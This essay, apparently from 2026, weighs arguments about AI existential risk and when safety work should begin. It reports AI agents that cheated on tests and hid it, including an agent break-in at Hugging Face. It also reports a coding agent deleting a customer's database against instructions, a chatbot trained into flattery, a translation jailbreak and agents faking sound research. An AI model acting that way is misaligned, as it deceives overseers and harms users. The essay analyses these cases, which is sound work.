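Religious expectation of the end times may make some people afraid of AI, but it can't explain the overall pattern of who is afraid. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans believed they were living in the end times. That belief was more common among Republicans than Democrats, yet by September 2026 liberals were much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity.

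Another explanation is that people see minds where there are none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this habit. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described a chase and a fight. The psychologist Justin Barrett argues that we evolved to detect other agents too readily, because failing to notice a predator is much more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one. People are more likely to make this mistake with a language model that writes fluent sentences than with a triangle.

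The habit may well make headlines about "rogue" AI more frightening. Seymour similarly writes that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. The Breakthrough Journal also sees little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but its account of the attack on Hugging Face still gives reason for concern. It explains that OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents kept cheating, and hid it, when they faced impossible tasks in a badly secured test. More capable agents might be dangerous for the same reason, even if they don't want anything.

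*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies the reasons people give and deliberately makes no claim about why they give them. The researchers used several language models to identify the premises behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of these opposing conclusions and judged that 82 per cent contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships.

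The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. On existential risk, they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The podcast's guests are a select group, and the reasons they give in public may differ from their private ones. Still, evidence could narrow these disagreements, and findings about Yampolskiy's status or LeCun's employer would not help.

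### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Ball says laws are urgently needed to address fraud, child abuse images, breach of copyright and fake videos that undermine democracy. He cites Jack Stilgoe, of University College London, who thinks claims about extinction can obscure such problems, whether or not anyone intends it. The Los Angeles Times commentary adds job losses and environmental damage from data centres to these problems.

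Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea on individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harm to society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe, but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

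The experiments had so many participants that a large distracting effect would almost certainly have shown up, so they are strong evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about biased software. But participants answered right after reading a few headlines, which is very different from seeing months of front-page coverage like that after Coxon's resignation.

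The results also don't show how institutions divide their time and money, because a participant can rate both extinction and fraud as very serious without having to choose between them. A legislature has a limited number of days, and a committee that spends one on superintelligence can't spend the same day on fake videos. If a foundation gives four of its ten research posts to people who study extinction, there are four fewer for people who study bias, even if every board member cares about bias as much as before. Graduates choosing a field face the same trade-off. To test for this displacement, a researcher would have to follow budgets, hearings and careers, or at least ask participants to divide a fixed sum between the two kinds of risk.

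Swoboda and colleagues look at evidence of that kind. They break the argument into the claims that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, allows companies to direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

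The claim about legislation is the easiest to check. In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on fake images and other current problems, and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics, as measured by internet searches, had grown or held steady, and that organisations working on it still received funding. Executives had power over policy long before anyone asked them about extinction, and in the tobacco and energy industries they used it to play risks down.

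This makes the broad version of the argument doubtful, though the evidence is thinner than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. Funding for AI ethics could hold steady and still be lower than it would have been without the competition. Their examples are also from 2023 and 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, politicians "have fallen over each other" to propose laws on AI research since Coxon's warning, and nobody seems to have checked whether they proposed fewer laws on fraud or fake images as a result. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are likely. For example, a developer who worries about bias may spend effort cleaning the training data, which does little to prevent a system from escaping control.

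Companies can also use the distraction argument. When Nick Clegg was head of global affairs at Meta, he doubted the speculative predictions about AI and said its current problems deserved our full attention. He may have been right, but Meta was building advanced AI and had an obvious reason to prefer that regulators focus on something else.

### Who gets the blame, and which disasters count

Ball makes a better argument that people who blame the machine may forget to blame the company. Journalists widely reported that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as though it were a criminal with plans of its own. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI's engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that they could have stopped it at any time if they had been watching. Ball adds in *We're all going to die, but not from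 AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate, partly by presenting its founders as geniuses whose work outsiders can't understand.

All of that can be true without making the danger smaller. People who fear a loss of control expect engineers to leave security gaps and fail to monitor them. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* attributes the break-in to terrible security rather than a malign intelligence. But a company with terrible security is a bad place to keep a system that can break into other companies. Stricter containment, closer monitoring and legal liability would reduce both the harm from ordinary security failures and the harm from a loss of control.

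The Breakthrough Journal complains more narrowly that people who focus on extinction overlook catastrophes that fall short of it. Its example is a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, could still die. A government concerned only with extinction would therefore ignore nuclear war, which would be absurd.

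Coverage of the same study shows how loosely commentators handle such evidence. The Los Angeles Times presents the study as reassuring, since all three routes would require human action and RAND thought that anyone attempting them would face great obstacles. The Breakthrough Journal reports that RAND found extinction through climate change plausible, because AI might secretly produce very strong greenhouse gases. It then reasonably asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

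Few people who warn of extinction would ignore a nuclear war. Hubinger's employer, for example, also tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, which could kill millions without ending humanity. But the complaint is still relevant to what these people should emphasise. A plan to stop criminals from using AI to make a virus doesn't depend on any theory about superintelligence, so a reader who laughs at the paperclip thought experiment may well support it.

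## How early safety work has to start

Someone can accept the warnings about advanced AI and still think that safety work can wait. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars depends on this idea. People can wait to buy an umbrella until rain is likely because buying one takes minutes. Safety work may take much longer, so it may have to start well before the danger is near.

Russell replied to Ng that when to start also depends on how long the protection takes to develop. If an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, he expects a worldwide emergency project would begin straight away, because nobody could say in advance how much time it needed. Not knowing how long the work will take is therefore a reason to start sooner. Unlike the asteroid, or the aliens who send word ahead, advanced AI has no known arrival date.

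In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener gave a reason why protection has to be ready before the danger. He accepted that people can in theory correct any machine they build, but thought they might be too slow. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. OpenAI did not link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

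### The chance of being late

Lead time is the time needed to find, test and install a protection, counted from the day work starts. Suppose that work starts *s* years from now and the lead time is *L* years, so the protection is ready after *s* + *L* years. If the danger arrives after *T* years, then

chance of being late = P(*T* < *s* + *L*)

where P means "the probability that".

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that dangerous AI will arrive within six years and a 50 per cent chance that it will arrive within ten. Protection against it would take six years to develop. If work starts now, there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI will arrive before the protection is ready. Waiting four years to start raises that chance to 50 per cent, because the protection would then take until year ten.

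Someone can accept the formula and still see little need to hurry. If a sceptic puts the chance of arrival at 2 per cent within six years and 5 per cent within ten, waiting four years adds only three percentage points to the chance of being late. Late protection also wouldn't always lead to catastrophe. If it makes a catastrophe 10 percentage points more likely than timely protection would, the first forecaster's four-year wait, which adds 20 points to the chance of being late, adds two points to the risk of catastrophe. It would add less if AI improves gradually and fails in small ways first, as Ben Garfinkel expects.

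According to the formula, a project that starts four years late will finish at the same time only if the delay makes the work four years shorter. Later researchers will certainly know more, but waiting would have to save at least a year of work for every year of delay, which is a lot to expect.

Some people would rather wait to start safety work until there is a sign that the danger is near. That works only if the sign comes early enough to finish the work. If the work takes six years, a sign that comes two years before the danger is four years too late.

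### Why more staff may not help

A government that starts safety work late may not be able to catch up by spending more. Extra people help with work that can be divided among them, such as checking a million lines of code, but not when each step needs the result of the one before. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers.

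Suppose four of the six years in the example are spent on steps that must be done in order, and two on work that people can share. Doubling the staff cuts the total to five years. Ten times the staff cuts it to 4.2 years, and no number of people can cut it below four. If the project starts four years late, even an unlimited staff will finish eight years from now, two years after an ordinary team that started today.

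Much safety work has steps that have to happen in order. To fix a fault that appears only in trained models, researchers have to train a model, find the fault, change the training and train another model. Then they have to check whether the fault is gone or the model has only learned to hide it. Nobody can find out how a system behaves after a year of use until people have used it for a year. Laws and technical standards are also slow, because people can't comply with them until someone has written them.

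A larger staff can still try more ideas at once, which makes it more likely that one of them works. So money spent late helps, but less than the same money spent early.

### Secrets with a shelf life

Cryptographers have used this reasoning for more than a decade. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and it depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that uses the physics of very small particles, could solve the problems behind most of today's encryption if it were powerful enough, though no one has built one that powerful yet.

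Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, explained why organisations may need new encryption long before one does. Let *x* be the number of years a secret has to stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to switch to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old kind. Mosca's inequality states that there is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

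Here *y*, the number of years it takes to switch to new encryption, is a lead time. The extra term *x* is needed because a spy can copy encrypted data today and keep it until a machine can decrypt it. People keep sending secrets with the old encryption during the switch, and the last of these has to stay safe for another *x* years.

MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US federal agencies must protect the keys of their most important systems by the end of 2030, replace digital signatures on those systems by the end of 2031, and convert the remaining systems by 2035. Protecting keys before signatures makes sense under Mosca's inequality. A spy can store an encrypted message now and read it later, but signatures are mostly safe until someone can forge them, so *x* is close to zero for signatures.

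Suppose an agency sends a medical file with the old encryption late in 2030, and the file has to stay private for 15 years. The old encryption must then hold until 2045. According to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, the industry doesn't expect quantum computers to be in widespread use before 2035. That still leaves ten years in which someone might read the file, and a spy might read it even earlier, since that would take only one machine.

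### Did AI break encryption?

Over the Thanksgiving weekend in 2026, people on social media claimed that Anthropic's AI had broken an important encryption method, suggesting that *z* had already fallen to zero. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard one of the leading AI companies had cracked 2048-bit RSA, which protects bank accounts and many other services. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15 per cent. As far as anyone has shown publicly, the rumour about RSA was false.

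Anthropic's announcement on 30 November was much narrower. Its unreleased models had found a way for a quantum computer to attack, in theory, some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new American standards meant to resist quantum computers. News' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, at the key sizes people use, the method is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist".

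The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new independent panel of 21 cryptographers, had seen the results two weeks earlier and agreed. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack "falls far short" of compromising the standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest keys. But the group expected someone to improve the attack soon and didn't know whether the improvements would matter in practice.

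Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government secrets, called for a faster switch to the new encryption. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some systems now in use. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, points out that the agency didn't name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the discoveries went beyond those already public.

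The NSA called the combined threat from AI and quantum computers "significant". But in a joint statement on the same subject, it and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explains that the agencies were answering different questions. One is whether anybody can break good encryption today, and the other, which Mosca's inequality addresses, is whether data that spies copy today will still be safe when somebody can.

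Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, hinted at worse. He said AI companies had briefed him and wrote, "This is no longer a drill." He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected. He gave no details, so outsiders can't check his claim, and his company sells protection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a better-documented reason for concern, a paper of 23 November in which researchers used AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on 2048-bit RSA more efficient. If a smaller quantum computer is enough for the attack, *z* is shorter than people thought.

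Organisations have nevertheless been slow to switch. ITPro cites a report that only 27 per cent of companies will have the necessary protection in good time. Gongora, in *Digital security*, writes that when his university colleagues raise the subject, organisations recognise the threat and agree that they must act, but then ask whether it couldn't wait a few more years. One of those colleagues is developing an encryption product, so Gongora has some interest in organisations acting sooner, but the reply he describes is still a clear case of people postponing action they agree is necessary.

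AI safety is harder to plan than this. Cryptographers have a working replacement, and a company can count the systems it has to convert, but nobody has a tested way to control AI more capable than its supervisors. Without one, we can't say whether *L* is three years or thirty.

### How small a risk is worth the work?

The formula gives the chance of being late for a danger, but someone who thinks the danger is very unlikely may not care about being late. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge research centres on AI and existential risk, writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy. A criminal court risks the opposite mistake, letting some guilty people go, because convicting an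 innocent person is worse.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had argued for hours that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA manager asked them, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Management claimed to aim for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman it was about 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

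Price suggests judging AI by a standard from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity. The figure is too simple for that purpose, because nobody could show that AI, or going without AI, is that safe, and aviation became that safe only after decades of crashes and repairs. It makes more sense as a threshold for deciding which risks to study. Paying a few people to study a very unlikely danger costs far less than closing an industry because of it, so closing an industry should require a much higher probability of harm.

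Price's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Dismissing the risk entirely requires extreme confidence, and Price asks whether people who do so have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 should ask how often experts who felt equally certain have been wrong.

Whether safety work is worth paying for depends at least as much on how far it would reduce the risk as on how large the risk is. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, and $100 billion of safety work would cut that chance by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent. On average, the work would save eight million lives at $12,500 each. American regulators will usually impose a safety rule that costs several million dollars for each life it saves, so this would be a bargain. But if the same money cut the same 1 per cent risk by only one part in a million,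 it would save 80 lives on average, at $1.25 billion each.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones pointed out in 2025 that if preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a government that cared only about human welfare would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. They break the risk into four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (*p*₃), and that goals which were right at first go wrong later and nobody can correct them (*p*₄). The chance of catastrophe is then

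*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four are 50 per cent, this comes to about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner find that such a government would pay "high amounts" to remove even a low risk, and might give up the technology if it couldn't remove the risk completely. It would accept the risk only if people's well-being kept rising without limit as they grew richer, and even then it would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

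They conclude that the world is spending too little on AI safety. This doesn't quite follow, because a willingness to pay to remove a risk doesn't show that anyone knows how to remove it. It does justify spending money to find out whether anyone can.

### Pascal's mugging

Calculations like these have a well-known weakness, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger asks Pascal for the odds that he'll keep his promise, then raises the reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. If Pascal goes by expected gain alone, he has to hand over his wallet to anyone who promises enough.

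The same trick could justify any project, since someone only has to claim that it might save enough lives. Price accepts this objection in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because experts' probability estimates are far from tiny. Price is right for anyone who accepts an estimate close to the median AI researcher's 10 per cent, since protecting people alive today is then reason enough to act.

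The case is less clear for someone who agrees with Yann LeCun, whose estimate Growiec and Prettner list as below 0.01 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, fewer than die on the world's roads in a year. That would justify some research, and the argument for it isn't a Pascal's mugging. But it wouldn't make AI the world's most urgent problem unless we also counted the vast number of people who might live in the future. An argument that needs those people to outweigh a tiny probability is open to the Pascal's mugging objection, and so is Roman Yampolskiy's appeal to the infinite value of the universe.

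The mugger also gives Pascal no reason to think that handing over the wallet is more likely to bring the reward than keeping it. A second stranger might promise the same fortune for refusing. Safety work faces a milder form of this problem, because it can speed up AI development by making AI more useful. Its supporters have to show with evidence, rather than by appealing to huge numbers, that it prevents more harm than it causes.

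Some people mistake the case for AI safety work for a Pascal's mugging, because a single researcher is very unlikely to be the person who prevents a catastrophe. A Pascal's mugging is an argument that uses enormous stakes to justify acting on a tiny probability. But a single voter in a national election or a single inspector in an aircraft factory is also very unlikely to make the difference. The relevant questions are whether the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success and whether one more person contributes a fair share to it.

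### Punch cards in a locked box

Scott Alexander's 2015 essay "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" discusses the best argument for waiting. His readers had compared AI safety to computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to solve hacking in 1945, they said, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. That would have been sensible then but useless against an email virus. Alexander took this argument seriously. He was more than 95 per cent sure of each step in the argument that AI would eventually become powerful enough for our survival to depend on its goals, but only about 50 per cent sure that useful research was possible in 2015 and that it should begin then.

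He replied that some problems don't depend on the design of the machine, and gave three examples. A machine that learns from rewards may find a way to seize the reward without doing the task. A machine that reasons about probabilities may reach absurd conclusions in unusual cases. And a machine may carry out an instruction literally, with results that nobody wanted.

Eleven years later, his list has held up only in part. Developers now struggle with the first problem all the time, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The second has mattered little in practice so far. The third looks different from what people expected, because language models are good at working out what we mean. But a model can understand what we want without pursuing it. Researchers in 2015 could therefore identify a real problem before the systems that would have it existed, but they couldn't tell which of their problems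 would matter most.

Alexander gave three reasons not to wait until safety work is clearly needed. An AI system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop obeying, so the need might never become clear. Progress might be sudden. Even if neither happened, the research would take time. The last reason is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on a particular theory of how AI will behave.

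Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, had treated the question more generally in a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk. He asked when an hour of work does the most good. One reason to wait is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help, so more of that work will be wasted. But there are also reasons to start early. It is easier to set a field or a project on a good course at the beginning than to turn it around later. People who study a subject now will be better at it when the danger is close. And a small group can grow, so a researcher who spends this year training two others may get far more done than one who works alone.

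Ord's considerations favor different work at different times. When the danger is far off, researchers should mostly learn, recruit and set directions, and leave targeted work until the specific problems are clearer. This is a better plan than doing nothing or designing every protection now, but a group that follows it can spend years growing and find that it has no time left to do the work. By late 2026, with some informed people expecting advanced AI within a year or two, anyone who believed those forecasts and followed Ord's advice would already be doing targeted work.

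The new encryption standards are a good test of the worry that early work will aim at the wrong targets. Anthropic wrote that its results lower its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so organisations that switched early may have to switch again. But CIRG advised them to carry on, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the old systems they would otherwise keep. It also recommended combining methods that depend on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly. Early work that might be wrong wastes much less effort if people can easily change it.

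### Leaving it to the machines

The newest reason for waiting is that AI may do the research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a result from automated alignment researchers, AI agents that work on alignment. If such agents keep improving, they might do in a week what takes a human team a year. In the invented example, suppose waiting four years would cut the remaining work from six years to one. The protection would be ready after five years, a year sooner than if people started now and worked without the agents.

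So waiting can pass the test, at least in theory. But a team can start now and also use AI later, and it will finish no later than a team that only waits. The argument for waiting is then that it saves money, because a machine will later do cheaply the slow work that people would have to be paid to do today.

One answer is that AI may become dangerous at about the same time it becomes able to help. A system that can do a year of alignment research in a week can probably do a year of capability work in a week too. Waiting for such a system would shorten *L*, but *T* would shrink as well, and the period when AI is able to help but not yet dangerous might last only months.

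People also have to check what the agents produce. When Anthropic's models attacked encryption, the company published proofs that a computer could verify, but no program can verify that a model will stay honest once it is more capable than its supervisors. A misaligned agent could even produce flawed research that looks right, and a team with no experience of its own would struggle to notice.

Growiec and Prettner describe the industry's main plan for alignment as an attempt to "muddle through" with a chain of automated researchers, each generation helping to train the next. Even under that plan, people must first decide which problems to give the agents, build tests that reveal bad answers, and make sure the first agents in the chain are trustworthy. Faster research also won't shorten steps that are slow for other reasons, such as passing laws.

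### What to start first

An early start helps most with slow work that money can't speed up. Training specialists, passing laws and agreeing on international standards all take years. Record-keeping also benefits from an early start. If nobody measures how often today's models deceive their users, researchers in 2030 won't be able to tell whether the problem is getting worse.

Work that would help with many kinds of AI is also fairly safe to start early. Littman's airbags have to be designed to fit the car, but roads, driving tests and accident investigators are useful for almost any vehicle. Similarly, a company needs to stop thieves from copying its models, limit what its agents can access, log what they do and be able to shut them down, whether or not the most important models turn out to be language models.

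Decisions that are hard to undo deserve early attention even when the danger is distant. Price quotes the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on how choices about a technology now can restrict later choices. For example, Sabin reports that the NSA's December warning covered equipment that keeps the same encryption for its whole working life. A buyer who chooses badly in 2026 may have to replace the machine and not just its software.

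Some safety work can wait until a system has been built, such as patching a flaw in one model's behavior or writing detailed rules for a particular design. Researchers who try to do this work now have to base it on today's technology, so it is unlikely to fit the systems that are eventually built.

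## Why safety and capability are hard to develop one after the other

A government could accept that safety work has to start early and still keep it apart from capability work. It might ask a team to finish the safety work before anyone builds advanced AI, or put the team in a separate institute whose staff never see an unreleased model. So the argument about lead time isn't enough to justify parallel safety work, which goes on during capability development at a pace meant to match it. The further argument has four premises:

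1. Some failures appear only in real systems, so nobody can finish the safety work beforehand.
2. Designs harden, so adding safety later is costly.
3. Safety is part of making a system work, so developers can't leave it to someone else.
4. A first failure may be irreversible, so developers may not get the chance to learn from accidents.

If some failures appear only in real systems, safety work can't be finished before those systems are built. Waiting to fix problems until after a system is built is also risky, because its design may be hard to change by then and some failures can't be undone. If safety is part of making a system work, the people who build the system have to do much of the safety work themselves.

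### Failures that appear only in real systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five safety problems that people could already experiment on. The six researchers, most of them at Google and OpenAI, wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended, and used an office-cleaning robot as their example. They left superintelligence aside because they thought such extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. The table sets the five problems beside the closest cases from later AI systems.

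| Problem | The cleaning robot | Later AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | A coding agent deletes a customer's live database |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess | Models cheat on tests of their work |
| Scalable oversight | Can't keep asking people whether a stray phone is theirs | A chatbot learns to flatter because approval is cheap to measure |
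| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | No clear case in a chatbot |
| Distributional shift | Cleans a factory as if it were an office | A chatbot refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Zulu |

The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who reported in July 2025 that a Replit agent had deleted it even though he had told the agent to change nothing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the chatbot had become too flattering. It blamed the flattery partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Zulu case comes from researchers at Brown University, who in 2023 translated harmful requests into languages rare online and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 often answered them. Safe exploration has mattered less so far, because language models learn mostly from text and on simulated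 computers, where a mistake usually harms nobody. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to a failure of safe exploration, since it happened during a test and not in a product.

This is a good record for a list from 2016, though the categories are broad. Almost any failure in an unfamiliar situation counts as distributional shift, so we would expect some failures to fit. Still, Amodei and colleagues were right that the problems would grow as AI systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complicated settings and acted with less supervision.

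The remedies that Amodei and colleagues suggested have had less influence. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for every change to its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing anything too. Or the designer might compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Or the designer might limit the robot's influence, using a mathematical measure of how many different outcomes it can bring about. On that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot very little influence, because the button has only two settings. Amodei and colleagues pointed out all these faults themselves.

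Companies now limit the damage from agents mostly by other means, such as written instructions, restricted permissions and a person who approves risky steps. The AI systems of 2016 couldn't follow written instructions, so nobody could have tested this safeguard then.

People often cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, as an example of early theory that came to nothing. From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, a programme of mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, and in 2017 it shifted towards work that involved more engineering. MIRI (2024) repeated an earlier verdict that the 2017 push had "largely failed". That verdict is about the engineering programme, not the earlier theory, so it doesn't show that theory failed where experiments would have succeeded. But MIRI also wrote that the whole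 field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that covers the theory as well.

One reader of MIRI's update objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. The reader pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein solved that problem by dropping an assumption they all shared. If this problem is similar, a few more original thinkers might still get far without experiments. MIRI itself concluded instead that governments should halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understand it much better.

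Researchers can do some safety work before a kind of AI system exists. Thinking ahead has helped them identify problems, but nobody has yet finished the safety work for a kind of system before building it.

### Designs that harden

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that while a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Similarly, a small town can put its main road almost anywhere, but once people have built shops and houses along it, moving the road means knocking those buildings down.

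Collingridge's dilemma warns against acting in ignorance as much as against delay, though people who want early safety work tend to stress the dangers of delay. A government that writes detailed rules too soon may write the wrong ones. Genus and Stirling list the remedies Collingridge proposed, which include keeping several options open, choosing technology that still works when people make mistakes, and preventing any one design from becoming entrenched. He also thought that many small units leave people more choices than a few very large ones. The AI industry has done the opposite, with a few companies training enormous models in enormous data centres.

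Control also depends on more than engineering. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support among the requirements for control. Engineers might therefore know how to fix an AI system while no law requires its owner to install the fix.

AI models themselves stay fairly easy to change. A company can replace a model within months and update it for every customer overnight. The things around the model are harder to change, including the data centres, the software customers have built on it and the habits of people who rely on it for work they used to do themselves. The basic method of training on text and then rewarding good answers is also hard to change. If that method turned out to be unable to produce a trustworthy system, the industry would have to start again with a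 method it doesn't yet have.

Engineers often cite a figure for how much more late repairs cost. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, reported in the 1970s that an error costs much more to fix the longer it stays in a program. This is plausible because changing one sentence in the requirements can mean rewriting hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and part of the manual. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that a problem is "often 100 times" more expensive to find and fix after delivery than during early design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was nearer 5 to 1. They also noted that good design could reduce the ratio even in large critical systems by confining most repairs to small, separate parts.

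The evidence behind the number is weak. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the effect back to Boehm's 1981 book and related work. One paper listed nine sources for the effect, but only one had data from real projects, and several were made-up examples. Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in the records of 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The table shows the median fix time in minutes.

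| Where the error came from | Fixed at the first review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Late repairs often took somewhat longer, but repair times varied so much that none of the differences in this table was statistically significant. The data can't rule out that delay doubles repair time, but they make a hundredfold increase very unlikely in projects like these.

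But these projects were mostly small. The median team had six people and worked for 61 days, using a method that requires developers to review their own work. The records also stop before delivery, and Boehm and Basili's ratio of 100 was for repairs after delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that older studies had reported steep increases before delivery as well.

An AI system in wide use is more like Boehm's large critical systems than a two-month web project, so late repairs may well be expensive. It also lacks the small, separate parts that keep repairs cheap. Programmers can usually find the faulty line in ordinary software, but developers can seldom find the part of a language model that makes it flatter people, and training it to stop may change other behavior. These are reasons to expect late repairs to be expensive, but they don't justify applying Boehm's number to AI, because nobody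 knows how much more a late repair to an AI system costs than an early one.

### Bridges that stand

Stuart Russell has remarked that civil engineers talk about building bridges, not about building bridges that stay up, because a bridge that falls down is a failure of ordinary engineering. He thinks safety should likewise be an ordinary part of building AI, and he calls the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective "simply bad engineering".

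Training on human feedback is the best example of safety work that made AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach an AI system a goal that nobody could write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these answers.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that continued a text instead of doing what the user wanted. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper, presents the solution as progress in alignment. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the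 same request, and a second model learned to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to give answers that the second model scored highly.

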